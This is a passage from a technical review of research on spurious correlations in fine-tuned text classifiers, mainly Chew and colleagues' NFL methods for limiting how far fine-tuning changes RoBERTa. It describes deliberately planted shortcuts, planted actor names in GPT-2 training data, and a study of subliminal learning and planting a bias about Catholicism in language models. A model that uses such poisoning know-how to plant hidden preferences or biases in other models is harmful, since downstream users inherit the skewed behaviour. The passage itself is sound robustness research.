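After fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" are words of complaint, those of "book" are words of praise and those of "people" are insults. Chew and colleagues conclude that the planted words have lost their meaning and become aligned with genuine tokens, so the classifier cannot tell the two kinds apart.

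The neighbour lists from before fine-tuning are less tidy than this account suggests. "Film" is an excellent neighbour for "movie", but the neighbours of "book" include "coal", "fuel" and "meat", as well as "cook", which may be there only because of its spelling. Chew and colleagues describe the original neighbours as loosely related. The lists from after fine-tuning also contain odd words, such as "creamy" and "shouted" near "movie". The change in sentiment is still obvious, and much easier to see than any loss of meaning.

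### The spurious score

To put a number on the change, Chew and colleagues defined a spurious score. They take a word's $K$ nearest neighbours before fine-tuning and its $K$ nearest neighbours afterwards, and ask how differently a reference model $f^*$ classifies them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| f^*(N_i^{\text{before}}) - f^*(N_i^{\text{after}}) \right|.$$

$N_i$ is the neighbour at rank $i$, and $f^*(N_i)$ is the probability of one of the two labels when the text is that neighbour alone. Chew and colleagues set $K$ to 100. The reference model is a RoBERTa classifier trained on the unbiased sample. A classifier trained on the filtered data would be a poor guide to which words are positive, since it has learned the planted correlations.

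An invented example with $K = 3$ shows the calculation for "movie", with $f^*$ giving the probability of a positive label.

| Rank | Before | $f^*$ | After | $f^*$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | film | 0.70 | flawed | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 2 | music | 0.80 | disappointing | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 3 | picture | 0.75 | wasted | 0.04 | 0.71 |

The differences add up to 2.14, and dividing by 3 gives a score of about 0.713, or 71.3 percentage points.

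These are the scores that Chew and colleagues measured:

| Training data | film | movie | people |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted correlations | 0.03 | 67.4 | 28.72 |
| Unbiased sample | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2.79 |

An average difference between probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the figures must be percentage points. There is no score for "book". Chew and colleagues averaged their accuracy results over three training runs but did not report the spread of the scores.

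The second row matters because fine-tuning normally rearranges representations by label. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) grouped the representations of labelled examples into non-overlapping clusters, each containing a single label. On a sentence-classification task with 50 labels, fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters in the last layer of the 110-million-parameter BERT from 162 to 51. On tasks where the labels were already separable, it pushed the clusters further apart. We should therefore expect some movement towards the words that signal a label even in a classifier with no planted shortcut. But ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased reviews gave "movie" a score of only 0.09, so the 67.4 comes from the planted correlation.

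"Film" is also a good control, because it means almost the same thing as "movie" and was among its nearest neighbours before fine-tuning. The filter probably even gave "film" a slight negative lean, since some of the deleted positive reviews that used "movie" must also have used "film". The score for "film" nevertheless stayed at 0.03, so the change in "movie" did not spread to its closest synonym.

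The size of a score is harder to interpret than its presence, because it depends on how the reference model rates single words. "Movie" scored 67.4, with mostly negative new neighbours. If the reference model had rated the original neighbours as neutral, at around 50%, the score could not have exceeded 50. It must have rated them about two-thirds positive or higher, on average, so it apparently treats words like "film" and "music", on their own, as signs of a good review. One-word texts are unlike the reviews it was trained on, and a different reference model could rate them differently and give a very different score for the same neighbours.

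The formula also compares neighbours rank by rank, so a change of order can count as a change of sentiment. Suppose three neighbours are rated 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and the first two swap places. The score is 53 points, although the neighbours are the same three words. Comparing the averages of the two lists would give 0. This probably made little difference for "film" and "movie", because their scores are so low after unbiased training, but it would matter for a word with both positive and negative neighbours.

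The result for "people" is weaker in two ways. If the reference model gave the original neighbours almost no chance of being toxic, a score of 28.72 means the 100 new neighbours averaged only about a 29% chance, so most may have been much milder than the insults in the published list. The filter also removed only non-toxic comments, so the filtered Jigsaw data would have contained more toxic than non-toxic comments unless Chew and colleagues rebalanced them. Such an imbalance could have shifted many words towards "toxic". A control word for Jigsaw, like "film" for Amazon, would have shown whether it did.

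### Weaker correlations

Real words rarely have a bias ratio of 1, so Chew and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with ratios of 0.8 and 0.9. They found the same pattern, but weaker. "Book" moved towards positive words and "movie" towards negative ones, and the separation became clearer as the ratio increased, as the toy model predicts. However, the only evidence is two plots, and Chew and colleagues report no spurious scores for these ratios.

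Another experiment gives better figures on imperfect shortcuts, though it measured predictions instead of neighbours. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify the reviews. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The planted names occurred in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. The classifier was right on 77% of test reviews with their original names. When the researchers replaced the original name with the actor linked to the opposite label, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points on average.

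With the names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review that contained the wrong actor. At the other extreme, Eshuijs and colleagues put each name in only 0.1% of the reviews and paired it with its usual label 80% of the time. Accuracy on reviews with the wrong actor still dropped by 4 points, so a shortcut can affect a classifier even when it is rare and unreliable. This makes it more plausible that Chew and colleagues' finding extends beyond perfect correlations, but it is not direct evidence of how a word's neighbours move.

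### What the plots can show

The plots for the weaker ratios use t-SNE, which arranges points from a high-dimensional space on a flat page. It uses the distance between each pair of points to calculate how likely they are to be neighbours, then searches for a flat arrangement that gives similar likelihoods. Chew and colleagues also made t-SNE plots for the main experiment, in which "book" and "movie" start side by side and end up among words of opposite sentiment.

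Such plots don't show distances reliably. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from barely clustered data, given enough dimensions, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. Suppose points are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 makes the squared distances 100 and 108, and the distances 10 and about 10.4. The t-SNE plot stays the same even though points in different clusters are now barely farther apart than points in the same cluster.

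Bergam and colleagues also show that tiny changes in the data can produce completely different plots. They took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the squared distances by about 1%, and got a variety of very different plots. In another test, adding a single point to data with two clear clusters destroyed the clusters in the plot.

This is a limited problem for the main experiment, because Chew and colleagues calculated the neighbour lists and spurious scores from the full vectors, not the plots. Even in the proof, the order of neighbours stays the same, as in the example above, where adding 99 doesn't change which points are closest to which. For the weaker ratios, the plots make it likely that "book" and "movie" moved apart, but they can't show how far. Calculating the spurious score at each ratio would show this without requiring a new method.

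### Faults of cosine similarity

The neighbour lists depend on cosine similarity, which can change even when the classifier's predictions do not. Suppose an encoder represents two words as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every word by ten turns these vectors into (10, 1) and (10, −1) and raises their similarity to 99/101, or about 0.98. If the classification head divides its first weight by ten, its predictions stay exactly the same, so the training data don't favour either version. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) identifies a similar freedom to rescale learned representations, and concludes that their cosine similarities can be arbitrary even when their dot products are not.

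Real encoders have coordinates as dominant as the first one in this example. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call them rogue dimensions. In the last layer of the RoBERTa version that Chew and colleagues used, randomly chosen pairs of tokens have an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 before fine-tuning. One of the 768 dimensions contributes 66% of that figure, and a second contributes another 26%.

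A large value shared by all words would raise every similarity but barely change their ranking, which is all that neighbour lists use. So Timkey and van Schijndel also tested how closely similarities computed with and without the rogue dimensions vary together. After they removed the three largest from RoBERTa's last layer, similarities computed from the remaining 765 dimensions explained only 30% of the variance in the original similarities. A handful of dimensions therefore heavily influences which words count as close. When they set individual dimensions to zero, they found that these few were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions.

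Word frequency also affects cosine similarity, which matters here because "book", "movie" and "people" are all very common words. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on pairs of uses in which a word has the same meaning. Each doubling of the word's frequency went with a cosine similarity about 0.01 lower. At that rate, a word a thousand times as common as another would have a similarity about 0.1 lower between its uses, with no difference in meaning to account for it.

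A simple correction is to subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which gives every dimension the same weight. When Timkey and van Schijndel did this, the similarities agreed better with human ratings in almost every layer of every model they tested. Comparing the ranks of the coordinates instead of their values also helped. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) likewise found that rank-based measures do better than cosine similarity for encoders whose vectors crowd together. Chew and colleagues used cosine similarity without any such correction.

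The weaknesses of cosine similarity do not explain away the central comparison. The researchers applied the same measure to "movie" after both kinds of training, and the word was equally frequent in both. A general fault in the measure should have affected both results, and it is hard to see how it could place complaints near "movie" and praise near "book" only when those correlations had been planted.

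The claim that the words lost their meaning is less certain. In the toy model, "movie" stopped being the nearest neighbour of "book" only because the sentiment coordinate had become so much larger. The coordinate that made the two words similar did not change. Fine-tuning may likewise have added a strong sentiment signal to "book" in RoBERTa and left most of what distinguishes books from films intact. Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning largely preserved the relative positions of the label clusters, which fits this reading better than a widespread loss of information. One could test it by removing the direction that separates positive from negative words and checking whether "film" and "picture" return to the neighbourhood of "movie", which would show that its meaning had not been lost.

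### Words without sentences

RoBERTa learned from running text, but the procedure gives it single words. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, describe a lone word as an unnatural input that the encoder has probably never received. They compared encoding words alone with averaging each word's vectors over many sentences, using four sets of word pairs whose similarity people had rated. Averaging matched the ratings much better for BERT, and the pattern held for the other encoders they tried. For the 12-layer RoBERTa, the input vectors, taken before the first layer, gave the best match on all four sets, whereas Chew and colleagues used vectors from the last layer.

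A more recent comparison, *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026), supports this. It used representations from ten pretrained models, including the larger RoBERTa, to predict 58 properties of words, such as their emotional tone and concreteness. Words in context gave better predictions than isolated words for every property, and the last layer was never the best. These models had not been fine-tuned for classification, and fine-tuning could make the last layer more informative about sentiment in particular. The results still help to explain why "coal" and "meat" appear among the original neighbours of "book".

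Chew and colleagues defend using isolated words because adding context would take too much computation. Bommasani and colleagues needed between 100,000 and a million sentences for 2,005 words, and RoBERTa's vocabulary is about 25 times as large. Chew and colleagues consider isolated words an acceptable compromise, since the method still revealed the main effect. This is a fair argument against using many sentences per word, but one short text per word can also provide context. Tikhomirova and Wulff tried this by placing each word in the same question about its meaning. It worked less well than averaging over 50 sentences, but better than no context.

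The average in the second step of the procedure raises a more specific doubt. Chew and colleagues describe it as the mean over the whole input. For a single-token word, the input consists of the start marker, the word and the end marker, so two of the three vectors belong to markers. In the standard RoBERTa classifier, as in BERT, the head takes the start marker's vector as input, so fine-tuning shapes that vector to carry the predicted label. Two words that the classifier labels negative will have similar start-marker vectors, and this alone could make them neighbours.

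To that extent, the neighbour lists would just reflect how the classifier labels one-word texts. They would still be evidence of a shortcut, since a sound classifier should not put "movie" with "disappointing", but weaker evidence that the representation of the word itself had moved. Repeating the analysis with the word's own vector, taken from ordinary reviews, would test whether it had.

### Whether the movement causes the errors

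Chew and colleagues call the misalignment of spurious and genuine tokens the heart of the problem. The classifiers whose planted words changed neighbours did make the expected errors. On Amazon reviews, standard training on the filtered data gave the robust accuracy of 53.3% mentioned earlier. On Jigsaw, accuracy was 86.5% on test comments with the planted correlation but 50.3%, no better than guessing, on unbiased comments containing "people".

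The movement and the errors occur together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. In the toy model, both come from the same training updates. Errors can also arise without any movement, as they did in Puli and colleagues' linear classifier, whose inputs were fixed. Only two of the three planted words have scores, which is too few to check whether words that move further cause more errors.

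Changing something inside a model and observing the prediction is a better test of cause. Eshuijs and colleagues did this with their actors' names. They ran the model on reviews in which a random name had replaced the name linked to negative reviews. During the run, they substituted internal values recorded when the original name was present. If a part of the network carries the shortcut, restoring its recorded values should bring back the name's effect even though the name is gone.

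The first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, contributed most to the information about the name. In the last layers, a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, then passed it to the position where GPT-2 makes its prediction. For positive reviews, the planted name lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points compared with a random name. Restoring only the values along this route lowered it by 11.0 points, or about 57% of the full effect. For negative reviews, where the name helped, the route accounted for 69% of the effect.

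The finding by Eshuijs and colleagues supports part of Chew and colleagues' explanation. GPT-2 attached evidence about the label to the shortcut word at an early stage, and that evidence changed the prediction. But Eshuijs and colleagues did not examine neighbours, and they studied names in GPT-2 rather than common nouns in RoBERTa. Their patching also left a third or more of the effect unexplained. Testing whether the movement of "book" and "movie" causes RoBERTa's errors requires interfering with that movement, which Chew and colleagues did by limiting how far fine-tuning could change the encoder.

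## Limiting how far fine-tuning may change the language model

If a classifier makes errors because "book" and "movie" move towards words of praise and complaint, preventing that movement should prevent the errors. Chew and colleagues tested this with NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"), a family of four methods that limit how far fine-tuning can change RoBERTa or its outputs. They trained on the same filtered reviews and comments, with the planted correlations left in. On Amazon reviews, robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to between 77.3% and 92.9%, depending on the method.

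Pretraining involves no sentiment or toxicity labels, so the pretrained encoder cannot have learned the planted link between "movie" and bad reviews. NFL therefore uses the encoder as a record of what words meant before fine-tuning. None of the four methods needs a list of spurious words.

### How the four methods work

Two of the methods freeze the encoder's parameters, and two let them change at a price.

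| Method | What training adjusts | Limit on the encoder | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | Encoder and head | None | 6 |
| NFL-F (frozen) | Head | Parameters fixed | 20 |
| NFL-CO (constrained outputs) | Encoder and head | Penalty for changing token vectors | 6 |
| NFL-CP (constrained parameters) | Encoder and head | Penalty for changing parameters | 6 |
| NFL-PT (prompt-tuning) | Added prompts and head | Parameters fixed | 100 |

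NFL-F uses the ordinary classification loss but trains only the classification head. Every text keeps its pretrained representation, so fine-tuning cannot change any word's neighbours.

NFL-CO trains the whole network and adds a penalty to the loss. For a text with $M$ tokens, let $u_m$ be the vector that the current encoder outputs for token $m$, and $u_m^0$ the vector that the pretrained encoder outputs for the same token in the same text. With $\ell$ as the classification loss, training minimises

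$$\ell + \lambda \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl(1 - \cos(u_m, u_m^0)\bigr),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If fine-tuning moves "movie" from (3, 4) to (−3, 4), the cosine similarity of the old and new vectors is 7/25, or 0.28, and the word adds 0.72 to the sum. Calculating the penalty requires the outputs of a second, unchanged copy of the encoder for every training text.

NFL-CP penalises changes to the parameters instead of the outputs. If $\theta_j$ is the current value of parameter $j$ and $\theta_{0,j}$ its pretrained value, the loss becomes

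$$\ell + \lambda \sum_j (\theta_j - \theta_{0,j})^2.$$

Suppose a parameter $\theta$ starts at 0.5 and the classification loss is $(\theta - 0.9)^2$, so standard training would move it to 0.9. With an added penalty of $\lambda(\theta - 0.5)^2$ and $\lambda = 3$, the total loss is smallest at (0.9 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.6, a quarter of the way from 0.5 to 0.9. The penalty keeps a parameter close to its starting value unless moving it further greatly reduces the classification loss.

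NFL-PT adds continuous prompts, which are extra vectors that the encoder processes together with the text. Gradient descent sets their values directly, so they don't have to correspond to real words. Chew and colleagues supplied 40 new prompts at every layer. Each prompt consists of two vectors of 768 numbers, so across 12 layers training adjusts about 737,000 numbers, less than 1% of the encoder's size. The encoder's own parameters stay fixed, but its outputs still change because each layer can mix information from the prompts into the word vectors.

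### Older methods with a new purpose

All four techniques existed before NFL. NFL-F is better known as linear probing, and computer vision researchers had used frozen networks this way since at least 2014. NFL-PT is an existing form of prompt tuning, which is usually chosen because it trains very few parameters.

NFL-CP is close to L2-SP, a penalty that Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended for image classifiers. Training commonly includes weight decay, a penalty that pulls every parameter towards zero. Li and colleagues argued that this makes little sense for a pretrained network, since its starting values already contain useful knowledge, and they pulled the parameters towards those values instead:

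$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|w_S - w_S^0\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|w_{\text{new}}\|^2.$$

Here $w_S$ stands for the parameters that come from the pretrained network, $w_S^0$ for their original values and $w_{\text{new}}$ for the new final layer, which has no original values. They aimed for higher accuracy on a new task with few training images and did not study shortcuts. They chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by cross-validation, testing each value on held-back parts of the training data.

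The forerunner of NFL-CO is learning without forgetting, a 2017 method for networks that learn one task after another. Before training on a new task, it records the old network's outputs on the new examples, then tries to preserve them during training. Li and colleagues report that the method's inventors also tried preserving the parameters, without interesting results. NFL-CO instead preserves the vectors of individual tokens, and it aims to improve the new classifier rather than protect performance on an old task.

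Limits on fine-tuning had already been used against shortcuts in text. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, studied models that were fine-tuned on only a few examples and judged two sentences to have the same meaning because they contained the same words. The models relied on this heuristic much more after fine-tuning than before, and a penalty that preserved the pretrained weights reduced the problem. Chew and colleagues added a comparison of four kinds of restriction against single-word shortcuts, with tens of thousands of training texts, and an explanation of the benefit in terms of neighbours.

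### Accuracy with planted shortcuts

The table gives average accuracy over three training runs, in per cent. "Biased" means test data with the same planted correlations as the training data.

| Method | Amazon, biased | Amazon, robust | Jigsaw, biased | Jigsaw, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| NFL-F | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| NFL-CO | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
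| NFL-CP | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| NFL-PT | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Standard, trained on unbiased data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

The last row shows RoBERTa's performance without the planted shortcuts. Standard fine-tuning on the filtered Amazon reviews scores 42.3 points lower in robust accuracy, and NFL-CP recovers 38.0 of those points. On Jigsaw, it recovers 30.6 of 31.9. These are large gains for a method that uses no additional data. NFL-PT did slightly better than NFL-CP on Amazon and slightly worse on Jigsaw, but Chew and colleagues do not report how much the three runs varied, so neither difference is good evidence that one method is better.

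NFL-CP still relies on the shortcut to some extent. It misclassifies 8.7% of Amazon reviews that contain a planted word, compared with 4.4% for the model trained on unbiased data. The average may also hide lower accuracy on reviews whose label contradicts the planted word. If half of the reviews had the label that the word predicts, and NFL-CP classified 97% of that half correctly, its accuracy on the other half would be 85.6%. Chew and colleagues do not report the two groups separately.

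NFL lowers accuracy on biased test data, by 0.4 points for NFL-CP on Amazon and by as much as 11.2 for NFL-F on Jigsaw. Part of this loss is harmless, because using the shortcut raises accuracy on biased data. This is why standard fine-tuning scores 95.7% on Amazon's biased test data, while the model trained on unbiased data scores 94.8%. It is therefore fairer to compare NFL with the model trained on unbiased data. By this measure, NFL-CP loses nothing on Amazon and 0.4 points on Jigsaw. NFL-F still loses 5.3 and 9.9 points, so freezing the encoder makes it a worse classifier in general.

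This also makes the robustness gap a poor guide to which method to use. On Jigsaw, NFL-CO is more accurate than NFL-F on both kinds of test data, yet it has the larger gap (−5.5 points, against −5.0 for NFL-F). The gap is smaller for NFL-F only because its accuracy on biased data is so low.

### Movement and errors

Chew and colleagues also calculated spurious scores for the two penalty methods.

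| Training | film | movie | people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, planted correlations | 0.03 | 67.4 | 28.72 |
| NFL-CO, planted correlations | 0.01 | 2.28 | 1.91 |
| NFL-CP, planted correlations | 0.01 | 4.83 | 2.00 |
| Standard, unbiased data | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2.79 |

Both penalties prevented most of the movement and greatly reduced the errors. This is better evidence that the movement matters than the earlier observation that movement and errors occur together, because the researchers intervened to limit the movement. The evidence is still indirect, since a penalty on every parameter or every token's vector also restricts other changes fine-tuning might make, including changes to how the encoder combines words into a representation of the whole text.

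The results do not support a simple link between movement and errors. NFL-CO kept "movie" and "people" closer to their original neighbourhoods than NFL-CP did, yet its robust accuracy was 5.6 points lower on Amazon and 7.5 points lower on Jigsaw. NFL-F allows no movement and has the lowest robust accuracy of the four methods. Among Chew and colleagues' own methods, a lower spurious score did not mean greater robustness, although they regard a low score as crucial to a robust model.

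NFL-F shows most clearly that a classifier can depend on a planted word without any movement. Its accuracy was 12.2 points lower on reviews with planted words than on the biased test data. The frozen representation of a review still contains information about whether "movie" occurs in it, and a head trained on filtered data can use that information, much as Puli and colleagues' linear classifier used a shortcut in fixed inputs. (Some reviews with planted words may also be harder for other reasons. Training a head on the same frozen encoder with unbiased data would show how much harder, but Chew and colleagues did not report that experiment.)

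They also assign NFL-PT a spurious score of 0, reasoning that the language model is fixed. The encoder itself is fixed, but the classifier runs it with prompts that can change the word vectors. Measuring the neighbours with the prompts in place could therefore give a different score. This would be worth measuring because NFL-PT is the most robust method on Amazon.

### Penalties on weights and penalties on outputs

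The difference between NFL-CP and NFL-CO is easier to understand in a linear model. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, derived exact solutions for one, in a study of models that match images with text. They compared L2-SP with distillation, which penalises differences between the outputs of the new model and those of an older one. Their formulas use matrices, but they become simple when written separately for each principal direction of the training inputs. Let $w^0$ be the pretrained weight along one such direction, $w^*$ the weight that fits the new training data best, and $s$ the sum of the squared input values along that direction. The two penalties then lead to

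$$w_{\text{weights}} = \frac{s\,w^* + \lambda w^0}{s + \lambda}, \qquad w_{\text{outputs}} = \frac{w^* + \lambda w^0}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a penalty on outputs lets every weight move halfway to its new value. A penalty on weights lets a weight move 90% of the way where $s = 9$ and 20% where $s = 0.25$, so it allows the most change along the directions in which the training data vary most. If a direction never occurs in the training data, $s = 0$ and the weight stays at $w^0$ under either penalty.

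Neither formula distinguishes a shortcut from a useful feature. Both blend $w^0$ with $w^*$, and $w^*$ includes whatever lowers the loss on the biased data. A penalty can only help to the extent that the pretrained weights are better than the new ones. It may also help least where it is most needed, because it is weakest along high-variance directions, which Holstege and colleagues identified with simple features.

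NFL-CP resisted a simple shortcut better than NFL-CO on Amazon and Jigsaw, the opposite of what that reasoning might suggest. This may be because NFL-CO measures change by cosine distance, which a few dimensions dominate in RoBERTa's last layer. Fine-tuning could therefore encode the planted label in the other dimensions while barely changing the distance. Repeating NFL-CO with standardised dimensions would test this explanation.

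Asadollahzadeh and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, to classify photographs from ImageNet, then tested it on four other sets of images, including sketches and artistic renditions. Average accuracy on those sets was 59.5% before fine-tuning, 57.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 57.3% with L2-SP and 59.6% with distillation from the pretrained model. L2-SP therefore had almost no benefit, and distillation did little more than restore the accuracy lost in ordinary fine-tuning. These test sets differ from ImageNet in style, whereas Chew and colleagues' tests remove one known correlation, so the two rankings need not conflict.

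In a smaller experiment, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues did build a shortcut into the fine-tuning data. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it on coloured ones, where 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 were red and 95% of those from 5 to 9 were blue. Ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy on the original digits by 37.9 points, L2-SP by 13.6 and distillation by 1.8. But with every method, the model also learned to use colour. The accuracy figures measure how well the model kept its original skill, which it can do while learning a shortcut for the new task.

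Distillation never lets the model reach $w^*$, however long training lasts. TRACER, the method that gives the paper its title, removes this limit by distilling from an average of the model's own earlier versions, with extra weight on the first and the most recent. It scored 65.5% on the four shifted image sets. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that, in the linear model, TRACER converges to $w^*$ along every direction present in the training data and leaves the other directions unchanged. Converging to $w^*$ is an advantage if $w^*$ is a good solution. But if the training data contain a planted shortcut, $w^*$ includes it, and TRACER removes the pull towards the pretrained weights that NFL relies on. The image results are therefore no reason to expect TRACER to outperform NFL on the filtered reviews.

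### When a penalty strengthens the wrong pattern

Chew and colleagues conclude that any sensible restriction that preserves the meaning of words helps a model to become robust, but the theory of shortcuts gives some reason to doubt this. In Puli and colleagues' example, a classifier relied on the shortcut because doing so let it fit the data with smaller weights. NFL-CP's penalty similarly favours small changes. If using a planted word required a smaller change to the encoder than using genuine words properly, the penalty would favour the planted word.

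*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports this kind of effect in language models. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs acquires a preference of that model, such as a liking for cats, although the training examples never mention it. Models with large trainable add-ons (a form of low-rank adaptation) barely acquired the preference from 10,000 examples. With a well-chosen penalty on the add-on's weights, they acquired it about as strongly as models with much smaller add-ons. In a related experiment on planting a bias about Catholicism, the researchers trained whole models and penalised their distance from the pretrained weights, as NFL-CP does. This penalty strengthened the bias only slightly.

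The result shows that holding a model near its starting point does not always protect it from unwanted patterns in the data. However, it concerns a hidden preference rather than a spurious word, and the effect was small in the setting closest to NFL. NFL-CP probably succeeded on reviews because RoBERTa already represents praise and complaint well, so the model needs little change to use them. NFL-F's accuracy supports this explanation, since a head on the frozen encoder classified 89.5% of the biased Amazon reviews correctly.

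### Choosing a penalty weight of 15,000

The results for NFL-CO and NFL-CP depend on $\lambda$. Chew and colleagues tried seven values on Amazon reviews: 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000. They used 15,000 for both penalties in all their experiments but do not say how they chose it. Among NFL's advantages, they claim that it needs no unbiased data, whereas several rival methods use such data to choose their settings. If they chose 15,000 because it gave high robust accuracy, they also used unbiased data to choose a setting.

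The weight of 15,000 has little meaning outside the original program. The two penalties measure different things, so the same weight doesn't make them equally strict. Taken literally, it is also very severe for NFL-CO. A classifier that left the encoder unchanged and gave every text a probability of 50% would have no penalty and a loss of 0.69. The best solution must do at least as well, so its penalty can average at most 0.69 per text. The cosine distances of all the tokens in a text could then add up to at most 0.69/15,000 on average, or about 0.00005. If the program averages over tokens where the formula has a sum, the limit is looser by a factor equal to the number of tokens in the text. Anyone who reimplements the method will probably need to search for a new weight.

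Choosing $\lambda$ in the usual way, by accuracy on held-out training data, would fail because those data contain the planted correlations. On them, standard fine-tuning, which amounts to $\lambda = 0$, is more accurate than every NFL method. Li and colleagues could choose their weight by cross-validation because they wanted accuracy on data like their training data. Making $\lambda$ as large as possible would not work either, because as it grows the encoder stops changing and both methods that use it turn into NFL-F, whose robust accuracy on Amazon is 14 points below that of NFL-CP.

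A more promising rule is to raise the weight until accuracy on the biased data begins to drop noticeably. Chew and colleagues found that higher weights improved robustness considerably while lowering biased accuracy only slightly, as this rule requires. However, it is hard to decide how large a drop to accept. If the limit were one point below standard fine-tuning, NFL-CP with a weight of 15,000 would pass on Amazon. NFL-CO on Amazon and both methods on Jigsaw would fail, although their robust accuracy is far better than that of standard fine-tuning. Choosing the right limit requires some idea of how much the shortcut contributes to biased accuracy.

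Chew and colleagues searched for a weight only on Amazon, but the same value also worked on Jigsaw, where it brought NFL-CP within 1.3 points of the model trained on unbiased comments. The task was different, although the encoder, the amount of data sampled and the strength of the planted correlation were the same. Developers may also be able to choose among the four methods without unbiased data. NFL-CP had the highest biased accuracy of the four on both datasets, so a developer going by that figure alone would have chosen the most robust method on Jigsaw and the second most robust on Amazon.

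The length of training could also matter. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), image models trained with L2-SP drifted from their pretrained parameters and then moved back towards them. If NFL-CP behaves the same way, a classifier whose training stops early might keep more of the shortcut than one trained for all six passes.

### Flaws in the pretrained model

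NFL can only be as good as the model it preserves. Chew and colleagues compared three encoders of similar size on Amazon reviews: BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, a later model with a different architecture and pretraining task. NFL helped with all three, and the robustness gap was smaller for the encoders they consider to have better initial representations. This fits their explanation, but they compared only three models, which differ in many ways besides the quality of their representations. A weight of 15,000 may also restrict one encoder more than another.

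They acknowledge that the pretraining text may contain spurious correlations of its own, which NFL does not correct. For example, if a director's name appears mostly beside praise on the web, an encoder may place it near words of praise before fine-tuning begins. NFL would then preserve the error, and the spurious score would not reveal it, because the score measures changes from the pretrained neighbours.

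*LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that fine-tuning a linear model never changes the weight of a feature that is 0 in every fine-tuning example. A pretrained model that relies on such a feature still does so after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data contain no spurious correlation. If the data do contain one, the model ends up relying on both that correlation and the feature from pretraining.

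Their worked example has five features. The ideal weights are (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), so the first and last features are spurious. The pretrained model has weights (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), so it relies on the first spurious feature. In the fine-tuning data, the first two features are always 0 and the last helps predict the label. Fine-tuning produces weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), while training from scratch on the same data produces (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). On four test examples in which neither spurious feature is related to the label, the average error is 1 for the pretrained model, 1 for the model trained from scratch, and 2 for the fine-tuned model, which relies on both spurious features.

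In this example, adding the NFL-CP penalty with a very large $\lambda$ returns the pretrained weights and lowers the error from 2 to 1, because it stops the model from learning the last feature. But no value of $\lambda$ changes the weight on the first feature, which both the data and the penalty leave at 1.

Roh and colleagues propose combining the pretrained model with a small model trained from scratch, so that each can compensate for the other's spurious features. In a synthetic test with one spurious feature from pretraining and another from fine-tuning, the combination reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 69.5% for training from scratch. In their main experiments, they chose the settings using only in-distribution validation data, as a developer without unbiased data would have to.

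They also found a case where freezing the language model made predictions much worse: predicting the sentiment of Amazon reviews with a 60-million-parameter version of Google's T5 model. They measured the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. Lower values are better.

| Training | In-distribution error | Out-of-distribution error |
|---|---|---|
| Training only the final layer | 1.343 | 1.487 |
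| Training from scratch | 0.900 | 1.089 |
| Fine-tuning half of the layers | 0.743 | 0.868 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.686 | 0.802 |
| LEVI | 0.587 | 0.691 |

Training only the final layer, the same technique as NFL-F, did worst here on both kinds of data, behind even a model with no pretraining. These reviews had no planted shortcut, so restricting the model could help less, and T5's frozen features were evidently inadequate for the task. On the filtered reviews, where a shortcut would have halved the classifier's value, RoBERTa's frozen features were good enough to make the same restriction worthwhile.

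## Whether the fault lies in the representations or in the final layer

NFL is based on the assumption that fine-tuning on biased data damages the encoder. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, attribute the problem to the classification head instead. They argue that standard training usually gives the encoder good representations of the genuine features, even when the classifier relies heavily on a shortcut, but that the head weights those features badly. If they are right, developers can fine-tune as usual and retrain only the head, without having to keep the representation of "movie" away from those of negative words.

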